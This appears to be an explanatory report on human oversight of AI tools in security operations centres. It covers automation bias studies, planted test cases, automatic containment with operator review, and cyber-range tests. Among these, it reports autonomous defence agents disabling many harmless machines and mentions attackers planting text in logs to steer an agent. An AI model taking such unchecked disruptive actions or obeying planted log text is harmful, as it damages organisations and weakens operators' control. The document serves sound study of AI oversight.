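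Operators can also drift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop work. In the simulated cyber range described in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, analysts at first checked everything the AI assistant suggested. As it proved accurate, they intervened only when they thought it necessary. The researchers present this as trust growing with experience and say that their scheme minimised the risk of automation bias. But analysts with automation bias would also check less, and only a count of the errors they let through could distinguish that bias from justified trust.

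A more accurate AI can make operators more likely to accept its wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If an analyst reads 40 alerts a shift and the AI is wrong on one in 20, the analyst sees two wrong verdicts every shift and has good reason to keep checking the AI's verdicts. If the AI is wrong on one in 1,000, the analyst sees a wrong verdict only once in 25 shifts and has less reason to keep checking.

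The second AI is still preferable, because an analyst who catches none of its mistakes lets one through every 25 shifts, while an analyst who catches half of the first AI's mistakes lets one through each shift. However, an attacker may find a kind of activity that the second AI always misjudges and use it repeatedly, and an analyst who no longer catches its mistakes would let the attack through each time.

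### Effort and attitude

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment outside cyber defence on what makes people accept wrong suggestions. They had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had actually prepared, and asked whether it was correct. Each participant checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

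A random half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they let more wrong ones through but also overruled fewer right ones. The abstract describes this as reduced engagement, but these participants were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), a difference that disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra effort changed the balance between the two errors without making people worse at the task.

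That balance matters in a SOC, where a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. A tool that lets analysts close an alert with one click but requires a written reason to escalate it would make misses more likely.

In a study by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also overruled more correct ones. Scepticism worked well because four in seven suggestions were wrong, and it would work less well with an AI that is right 95% of the time. The study measured attitudes using an earlier survey, which fewer than half of the participants had taken.

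Participants also caught some kinds of mistake far more often than others. They caught 82% of the suggestions with altered digits, which they could spot by comparing two numbers, but only 31% of those that misapplied the rules for what counts as an emission, although the rules were on the screen. An analyst is similarly more likely to notice a miscopied address than a verdict based on a wrong idea of what is normal on the network.

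Two other results are less encouraging for managers. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, but it was only £0.75, and other experiments have found that people rely less on an AI when more money is at stake. It also made no difference to participants' later behaviour whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. The International AI Safety Report says early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but ten screens may be too few to test that. An analyst's first month with a tool could matter more.

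Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors people would have made without them.

### Military cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues did account for what people would have answered without advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

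In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on 3.9% of trials and the public on 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. On trials in which it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers on 8.5% of trials when told that the AI had been tested extensively and on 4.6% when told that testing was still under way, but this information made little difference to the public.

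Military training is one possible explanation, but participants were not randomly assigned to it. In the practice rounds, where everyone received feedback, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this too, but the groups also differed in sex and knowledge of AI, and the public took the test three years earlier. The comparison measured only errors of commission, since participants had no chance to act when there was no advice.

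The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice on 44.4% of trials and the public on 45.1%, and concludes that people discount right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. That conclusion is doubtful. The cadets had 516 trials with AI advice, and the AI was right on about half, so a rate of 44.4% (229 trials) would mean they rejected right advice almost nine times in ten, although most of their first answers were probably right too. The count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

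### Help that works only when the AI is right

An ideal assistant would help people most when it is wrong, by giving them the information they need to notice the error. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. They used nine public datasets, covering subjects from general knowledge to spotting deception, and selected the questions on which an AI model was least confident. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

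This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, though the help didn't make people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right, which is a reason to be careful about the order in which a SOC tool lists possible explanations.

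The study also shows that a reviewer may have little to correct. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Giving people exactly those questions would have raised the AI's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, but dividing the questions by confidence raised it by only 0.4. The participants were members of the public without specialist knowledge, and some of the questions were very difficult. Analysts who know their own network should have more to add, as the South Florida analysts did when they recognised students' tunnels.

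### Experts who catch mistakes

There is some evidence that automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. In their 2025 review, Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the nine tested experts on a realistic version of their own work and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. However, these are counts of studies, and a small study of experts can easily miss a real bias.

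Court review is a closer parallel to triage because it also involves a long queue and little time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM assistant on debt cases in which the creditor sought to win by default because the debtor had not responded. Reviewers check these cases against a list of legal requirements. The assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and linked it to highlighted passages in the case file.

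In one experiment, 66 law students were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes, but unaided students judged slightly more of those items correctly, so some over-reliance remained. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone.

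The students were not experts in debt cases, so expertise cannot be the whole explanation. They had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case, compared with about four for court staff. Most importantly, they could check a recommendation by reading a short quotation, such as the date of a last payment, in its original context. The assistant was right on 87–98% of items, depending on the requirement, which left few mistakes to study.

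The phishing trial still gives reason to doubt that experience protects people, because its participants were professionals doing something close to their usual work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, draws a similar lesson from Airbus and Boeing aircraft, whose interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

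### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell analysts to be careful. In the South Florida SOC, Banstola and colleagues briefed analysts on the agent's limits and told them to treat its output as decision support, not as an authority. The analysts overruled many of its "malicious" verdicts but accepted every "benign" one, and nobody tested whether the briefing made a difference. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, recommends that tools show their past reliability and the options they rejected. Both are sensible design requirements, but the review did not test them.

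Other remedies change what operators do.

| Remedy | What it should reduce | Evidence from security analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict | Errors of commission | No known trial |
| Planted test cases | Lapses in attention | Used to measure performance, not to improve it |
| Sampling closed alerts | Errors of omission | No known trial |
| Manual practice | Loss of skill | No known trial |
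| Feedback on one's own errors | Over-reliance and disuse | No known trial |

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing techniques make people think before they accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists one of them, deciding before seeing the AI's answer, among the techniques that reduce over-reliance. The usual reference, "To Trust or to Think" (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021), reports an experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

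People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, the experts moved across an important threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

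The reported rate of automation bias is 7% (38 of 560 assessments). This understates the risk of accepting wrong advice, because the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right. The study also had no group that saw the AI's estimate from the start, so it can't show how much worse the experts would have done if they had not made their own estimates first.

A SOC could avoid some of these reversals by sending disagreements between analyst and AI to a second analyst. The greater drawback is time, because an analyst who decides before seeing the AI's verdict does the whole job unaided. Deciding first makes sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as disconnecting a hospital's laboratory, but not for every phishing report. Where an AI gathers the evidence, the tool could show it immediately and withhold the verdict until the analyst has answered. This keeps most of the time saving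 but doesn't help if the AI has left out important evidence.

The AI could also withhold verdicts it is uncertain about. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the overall harm from automation bias among clinicians but increased false negatives. A SOC should therefore be wary of it, since missed attacks are the errors it most needs to avoid.

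### Planted test cases

SOC analysts look for rare events and cannot know how many they have missed. Staff at LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, have a similar problem and inject artificial events to find out how many they miss. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to cyber defence. Its software assembles an attack from recorded network traffic, adapts it to the organisation's own addresses and injects it at a time the analysts do not know. It then compares the analysts' report with the details of the injected attack.

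In one experiment, 124 students worked as analysts on either a well-configured or a poorly configured version of a university's real SOC infrastructure. Planting attacks made it possible to measure how much the configuration affected the students' accuracy. This is good evidence that planted attacks can measure a SOC's performance, but it doesn't show that they keep analysts alert. The experiment also didn't test whether students followed wrong advice from an AI.

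To measure over-reliance, a SOC has to plant cases in which the AI's verdict is wrong, as the phishing trial did. A few per analyst would be informative. Suppose a manager gives each analyst ten over several months and looks more closely at anyone who misses four or more. If the phishing trial's rates apply, an analyst who misses 46% of the planted cases would reach that limit about three times in four, while one who is unaffected by the AI and misses 17% would reach it about one time in 14.

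Planted cases have risks. An analyst may disconnect a real machine because of a planted alert, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the analyst gives a verdict. Analysts may also dismiss a real intrusion as another test. A SOC that invents wrong AI verdicts could teach its staff to distrust a good tool, so it would do better to reuse cases that the AI really got wrong. Roden's checks for alarms that are too easy or that fail to separate strong analysts from weak ones would help in choosing those cases.

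### Sampling closed alerts

Planted cases can test operators, but sampling the AI's verdicts finds its real mistakes. Such sampling is needed in systems like the one built by Tsegai and colleagues, who instruct the final agent that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert and may mean that no person ever reviews it.

The sample is less useful if reviewers know that the AI has closed the alerts. By the earlier estimate for the Sophos filter, a random 1,000 closed alerts would contain about three that deserved investigation. If reviewers behaved like the analysts in the phishing trial, they would find 2.5 of the three on average without seeing the verdict and 1.6 with it. A SOC that showed its reviewers the verdict would considerably underestimate how many such alerts its AI closes. Mixing the sample into the ordinary queue, as a SOC could do with cleared emails, solves this only if the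 tool also hides its verdict on the new alerts. Otherwise reviewers could recognise the sampled alerts by their missing verdicts.

Sampling can't reveal an attack that raised no alert, and four of the NCSA's 11 attacks raised none. Rosso and colleagues' method can test whether an attack raises an alert, because it injects the attack into the network traffic rather than the queue.

### Manual practice and feedback

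Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Manual practice would add little time in a SOC. If a ticket takes 10 minutes with an AI agent and 20 by hand, working one ticket in ten by hand raises the average to 11 minutes and keeps nine-tenths of the time saved.

No trial seems to have established how much practice analysts need, or how quickly they lose the skill without it, but research on other kinds of work gives some reason for concern. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of knowledge workers in which fluent help from an LLM left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Beck and colleagues cite another in which people performed better with an AI but were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. Analysts' belief that they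 can still do the job is therefore poor evidence that they can, and a SOC should test them with a timed case.

Analysts seldom learn whether they were right, because nobody reinvestigates most closed alerts and another team may discover a missed attack months later. Planted cases, samples and hand-worked tickets supply known answers, so a SOC that uses them can give analysts feedback with little extra work. For instance, an analyst could work a sampled alert by hand and then see the AI's verdict, with a colleague settling any disagreement.

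Feedback should cover both missed attacks and false alarms. An analyst who hears only about missed attacks will learn to escalate everything, and one who hears only about false alarms will learn to close too many alerts. It would be more useful to tell an analyst, for example, "You accepted five of six wrong verdicts on login alerts, and overruled nine right ones on cloud storage." The analyst then knows to trust the tool less on login alerts and more on cloud storage.

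Analysts may not welcome these remedies. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they wanted tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated rather than shared. The survey measured preferences, not performance. But most of these remedies make shared work slower and more demanding, and analysts with a full queue are unlikely to use them unless managers set aside the time.

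## Automatic containment with an operator supervising

Asking analysts to decide before they see an AI's verdict works only when they have enough time. Some attacks leave very little time, so SOCs let a tool contain them at once and have an operator check the result. The operator then has to find and undo mistakes that have already taken effect.

### From trigger to log

An on-the-loop system goes through seven steps, and each can fail in its own way.

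| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sensors report activity that fits an attack | One noisy sensor sets off the whole cycle |
| Confidence test | The tool compares its estimate with a threshold | The estimate is overconfident |
| Permitted actions | The tool checks what it may do to this machine at this time | The list omits a planned migration |
| Action | The tool suspends an account or isolates a machine | The command fails, or cuts off more than intended |
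| Notice | The operator learns what the tool did and why | The operator overlooks it |
| Reversal | The operator can undo the action | Nobody has tested the undo command |
| Log | The system records the evidence, the action and the response | An intruder edits or deletes the record |

Microsoft Defender has a feature of this kind, automatic attack disruption. Partyka's (2024) presentation on the product, *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption*, gives an example of a trigger. An employee clicks a link in an email, the employee's computer connects to an internet address, and someone signs in to the employee's account from that same address. Each event is common, but together they suggest a stolen login. The presentation puts the tool's confidence at "99%+", a vendor's claim. If it means that 99 of every 100 containments are right, a company with 300 a year would still have three wrong ones.

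The tool can then suspend the account or contain the device, which Microsoft describes as blocking communication with it in both directions. The older form of containment works through neighbouring computers that run Defender. A preview released in May 2026 cuts off the suspect device itself, according to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*. Microsoft is also extending automatic actions to outside services such as Okta, which manages logins. The operator sees a highlighted notice under the incident's title and a label on each contained device or account, and can undo past actions from a list. In *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, Microsoft tells operators to finish investigating before releasing anything. This is sensible if the attack was real, but it prolongs the interruption if it wasn't.

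*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) focuses on the list of permitted actions. It borrows from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and weather in which the car may drive itself. Its list for a SOC covers the type of machine, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the response. In its example, a tool may isolate a test computer on its own but may never revoke logins across a whole organisation. During maintenance, or when the tool lacks up-to-date information about planned changes, it may only propose actions. Signs of serious ransomware can temporarily widen what it may do.

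To explain why time belongs on the list, they describe a tool that detects bulk file renaming on an important server and disconnects it, although the cause is an approved migration. That case is invented, but a real one occurred in April 2010, when an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows file for a virus and quarantined it on large numbers of computers. Many of them lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. The update had in effect disconnected the machines that needed the correction, so IT staff had to repair many of them by hand. An operator would have the same problem undoing a mistaken disconnection with a tool that depends on the network.

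### What the operator has to see

Kang and colleagues argue that a dashboard provides oversight only if a qualified person can understand an action and override it in the time available. They measure this as the probability of a qualified override within a set time limit, which a SOC can estimate from acknowledgement times, tests of the override command and on-call records. When they assess responsibility after an incident, they count a low probability against the organisation that deployed the tool.

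The share of notices acknowledged in time should be broken down by shift. Suppose operators acknowledge 95% of notices in time by day and 40% at night, and two-thirds of containments happen at night. The overall figure is 58%, which hides how weak the supervision is when the tool acts most. An acknowledgement is also poor evidence of judgement, because an operator can click on a notice without reading it.

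For a timely stop or reversal, the AI's analysis has to put these things on one screen:

- what the tool did, to which machines and accounts, and what else depends on them;
- the evidence for an attack, the evidence against it, and the tool's confidence;
- whether the action was within the permitted list, and which change records the tool checked;
- how soon the harm from a mistaken containment becomes hard to undo;
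- how to reverse the action, and when someone last tested the reversal;
- whether the operator's own command has taken effect.

Kang and colleagues ask for most of these. The countdown is an addition to help an operator with several notices open decide which to read first. For example, an accountant whose account is suspended can wait ten minutes, but a server that processes the day's payments at 17:00 has to be working by then.

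The need for confirmation comes from research on CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network used to compare software agents that defend it by themselves. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found that the simulator silently discards any command sent to an agent that is still carrying out its previous one. They wrote a scripted supervisor that overrides the agents, and compared sending its commands immediately with holding them until the agent was free. Holding them improved the score by 25.3 and 27.6 points per simulated attack for the two agents they tested, whose usual losses were about 190 and 130. Much of that gain came from avoiding the simulator's penalty for discarded commands, so it is partly an artefact of the scoring. Against an attacker trying to cause disruption, the gain rose to 172.7 and 316.3 points, and the penalty was only a small part of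 it. Without a confirmation on the screen, a human supervisor whose command was discarded would believe that the agent had obeyed.

Operators also need warning before the automation reaches its limits. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, give the example of an unmanned boat that holds its position by running its engine harder and harder to compensate for a current or a fouled propeller. The operator sees a boat in the right place until something breaks. In a SOC, a tool might isolate two laptops in one hour, five in the next and 11 in the third. Each notice could look reasonable, but the trend would be a sign that an attack is spreading faster than the tool can contain it or that a detection rule has gone wrong. Cowen and Williams prefer a design in which the operator must consent to each action, except when there is almost no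 time to react, though they write about weapons and report no trial.

### When to act before approval

The case for acting first can be worked out from five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the activity is an attack;
- *L*, the loss per minute while an attack continues;
- *t*, the delay before someone approves, in minutes;
- *C*, the cost per minute of containing something harmless;
- *r*, the time until someone reverses that mistake, in minutes.

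If the tool waits and the activity is an attack, the organisation loses *L*·*t*. If the tool acts first and the activity is harmless, it loses *C*·*r*. A real attack will put the machine out of service for repairs either way, so that cost cancels out. Weighting each loss by its probability, the tool should act first when

*p*·*L*·*t* > (1 − *p*)·*C*·*r*.

The numbers below are illustrative. They assume *p* = 0.6, *L* = 2,000, *t* = 15 and *r* = 20.

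| | Laptop | Central server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per minute of a wrongful containment (*C*) | 500 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Expected loss from acting first | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Act first if *p* is above | 25% | 87% |

The tool should therefore isolate the laptop at once and get the operator's approval before isolating the server. The last row is the rule rearranged to give *C*·*r* ÷ (*L*·*t* + *C*·*r*). If the tool's 99% ratings were correct 99% of the time, it could isolate both machines without waiting for approval. If they were correct only 80% of the time, isolating the server first would lose 40,000 on average, compared with 24,000 for waiting.

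Using the same *L* for both machines is probably wrong, because an intruder on a central server can usually do much more damage. If *L* is 20,000 for the server, waiting would cost 180,000 and the tool should act first. An organisation that can put a price on an hour's outage but has never estimated the damage an intruder could do in that hour will tend to wait too often.

A long approval delay does not necessarily favour acting first, because the person who would approve an action is usually also the one who would reverse it. In the example, *r* is the 15 minutes before the operator looks plus five minutes to undo the action. If the operator is away for two hours, waiting costs 144,000 on the server and acting first costs 500,000. No delay is long enough to justify isolating the server first at these rates, because each minute of waiting costs 1,200 on average and each minute of mistaken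 isolation costs 4,000. For the laptop, acting first costs far less at any hour.

So far the operator has always judged correctly. If operators make the same mistakes whether they are approving or reviewing, the mistakes add equally to both sides and the rule stays the same. They may well judge differently, though, once the tool has acted. Suppose an operator who is asked for approval refuses 10% of real attacks and approves 5% of harmless ones. The same operator, reviewing afterwards, is more inclined to leave things as they are, and so wrongly releases only 5% of real attacks but leaves 25% of harmless machines contained. Let *M* be the further loss when an intruder is left to carry on, and *W* the further cost when a harmless machine stays cut off. The rule becomes

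*p*·[*L*·*t* + (0.10 − 0.05)·*M*] > (1 − *p*)·[*C*·*r* + (0.25 − 0.05)·*W*].

If *M* is 200,000 and the harmless machines stay isolated for eight more hours, the comparison for the laptop changes from 18,000 against 4,000 to 24,000 against 23,200. The advantage of acting first almost disappears, even though the laptop was the easy case. In practice its owner would probably phone the help desk within minutes, which makes *W* much smaller. But if only a monthly payroll program uses a suspended account, nobody may complain until payday, so the tool should be slower to suspend such accounts or should schedule a second review.

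The rule also assumes that containment stops the loss. In its ransomware guide, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns that attackers who notice a response may spread further or start encrypting files early, and advises isolating systems in a coordinated way. Cutting off one laptop while the intruder controls ten others could make things worse. If containment stops only part of the loss, the left side of the rule shrinks in proportion.

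Even so, a partial measure can be the best choice for an important machine. Suppose blocking only the server's outside connections stops 70% of the loss and costs 1,000 a minute if it is a mistake. In that case, acting first saves 12,600 and risks 8,000, so the tool should block those connections at once and ask the operator about the rest. Microsoft has moved in this direction. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes containment that takes account of a device's role, so that critical systems keep some of their functions.

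### Tests of agents that act by themselves

Organisations have long used fixed rules to block or isolate machines automatically. Agents that learn how to respond are less mature. Rice and colleagues know of none in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Most tests of such agents take place in simulators.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad et al., 2026) describes a more realistic test, run on a network of 37 virtual machines at a Swedish defence research facility. The network had an automated attacker and simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. A defender could power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Each run lasted two hours and produced two penalty scores, one for machines the attacker controlled and one for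 machines the defender had disabled. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same task.

| Defender | Focused attacker: damage | Focused attacker: disruption | Exploring attacker: damage | Exploring attacker: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Learned agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
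| Learned agent, trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

Against the focused attacker, every automatic defender led to greater total losses than no defence. The agents reduced damage more than the people did, but they disabled far too many machines. Even the best agent, which was trained with false alerts, caused about five times as much disruption as the people. Compromised machines would have to count about 3.4 times as heavily for that agent to do better than no defence against this attacker. The people barely matched no defence against the focused attacker, but against the exploring attacker their total losses were about a quarter of those with no defence.

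False alerts explain much of this. The simulated staff roughly doubled the rate at which harmless activity looked like a step in an attack, and against the focused attacker they raised the agents' total costs by 80–109%. Neither of the two commands could undo a containment, so a machine that an agent disabled by mistake in the first few minutes stayed disabled until the end. The test is therefore a good guide to what happens with nobody on the loop. A supervisor with an undo command might have removed a large part of the disruption, but the researchers didn't test that combination. The people's results also come from only three runs against one attacker and two against the other.

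Scores on CAGE Challenge 4 are hard to interpret. Rice and colleagues ran the same agent several times on identical networks and got averages that differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. When the agent called KEEP restored a machine from a clean copy, it was right by its own criterion only 45.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the researchers' scripted supervisor. But when the supervisor sent commands without checking whether the agent was busy, the score was 333 points worse than with KEEP alone, mostly because of penalties for restorations that never ran. When the supervisor waited until the agent was free, there was no clear difference. A supervisor with better judgement than the agent may therefore not measurably improve the score in this simulator.

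No published study appears to have measured how often people supervising an autonomous cyber-defence agent overlook a wrongful containment or reverse a correct one. Experiments that involve people usually have them do the defending themselves. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024) had people play a CAGE scenario to compare them with a model of human decision-making. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 online participants played 40 rounds against a simulated attacker and made the final choice in every round. Half of the participants saw a model's probabilities on the screen.

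Two projects come closer to supervision. *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2026) gave a simulated defence agent a security expert's instruction to protect the main servers, and the agent accepted more risk elsewhere to do so. This is evidence that an operator can set an agent's priorities in advance, but not that an operator can catch its mistakes. Blakely, Billings and colleagues tested a prototype with real operators in 2022 (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). The six teams' objectives included monitoring a simulated power grid. With so few teams, differences in skill between them could easily outweigh the effect of the agent.

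Researchers could run a trial in which they plant wrongful containments among correct ones, as the phishing trial did with wrong verdicts, and record how many the operators reverse, how long they take and how many correct containments they undo. A SOC needs these figures to apply the act-first rule and now has to guess them.

### Is approval too slow?

The argument against requiring human approval is older than current AI. At a workshop in Prague in 2017, a NATO research group concluded that defence agents would have to react far faster than people can. A more recent opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that as long as a person has to decide, the whole response runs at human speed, while an attacker who has removed that step can move faster. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, according to which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack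 that exploits it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026.

The tracker is better evidence for automatic patching than for automatic containment. If attackers need a day to exploit a flaw, a 15-minute approval adds little to the weeks that many organisations take to install an update. Containment begins once an intruder is inside, so the relevant measure is how quickly the intruder does damage.

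The piece's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that when reviewers can't check what they approve, the organisation accepts the delay of review and gets no safety in return. Its example, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. Microsoft hired Americans, known as digital escorts, to enter the engineers' changes, but the escorts often didn't understand what they were entering. An analyst who approves 200 isolations a night may be in much the same position.

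But a person who can't judge an action beforehand may not be able to judge it afterwards either. Moving operators from in the loop to on the loop removes the delay but doesn't give them the understanding they lack, and the agents in the Swedish test show the harm that fast, unsupervised action can do. It is better to use people's time where their judgement makes a difference. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that organisations should decide what to automate according to the consequences. Actions that are hard to reverse or that change who has access to what would need approval, and the tool should be unable to take some actions at all. The opinion piece itself reaches a similar conclusion, recommending rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

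Slankamenac also wants business leaders to decide which processes can tolerate a mistake. He guesses that 1–2% of automatic actions might need reversing, but the Swedish agents did far worse. His advice on enforcement is more useful. Telling an LLM in its instructions not to disable an administrator's account will probably work, but if the restriction matters, the agent's own login should lack the permission. This also limits what an attacker can achieve by planting text in the logs.

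Kang and colleagues ask for two people to approve any high-impact action that affects logins or customers, but they also describe high-impact actions as automatic, with people reviewing them afterwards. Requiring two approvals before the action would put the operators back in the loop, and at night getting those approvals could take longer than the attack. A SOC that adopts the framework will have to decide, for each action, whether people approve it beforehand or review it afterwards.

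### What official bodies advise

Official guidance accepts automatic containment in principle but gives little help in deciding when to use it. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, lists containment by security tools and containment by responders as examples of good practice but gives no test for choosing between them. In May 2025 CISA and its Australian counterpart published joint guidance on SIEMs and on the software that runs automatic responses. It describes a main difficulty as ensuring that this software acts only against real attacks, without disrupting normal activity or getting in responders' way. It also advises organisations to have a SIEM that produces accurate alerts, in effect raising *p*, before they automate the response.

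Brian Hermann heads cyber programmes at the US Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's shared networks. In June 2026 he said that AI could eventually take over 75–80% of a defensive operator's routine work. According to MeriTalk, he argued that defence can't always wait for a "man in the loop", but that the Defense Department isn't yet ready to let AI make defensive decisions at scale. It would first have to know how to accredit an AI's decisions and how to be sure that an adversary hadn't poisoned or hijacked the system.

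Hermann described a staged path. At first the AI writes a response rule and a person approves it before it takes effect. Later, once operators are comfortable with the results, some rules take effect immediately. Even in the first stage, operators are on the loop for individual containments, because an approved rule may isolate a computer days later without further approval. Approving a rule has one large advantage over approving an action, which is that the operator can run the rule over a month of past alerts and count how many harmless machines it would have cut off. An analyst deciding on a single alert has no comparable way to check.
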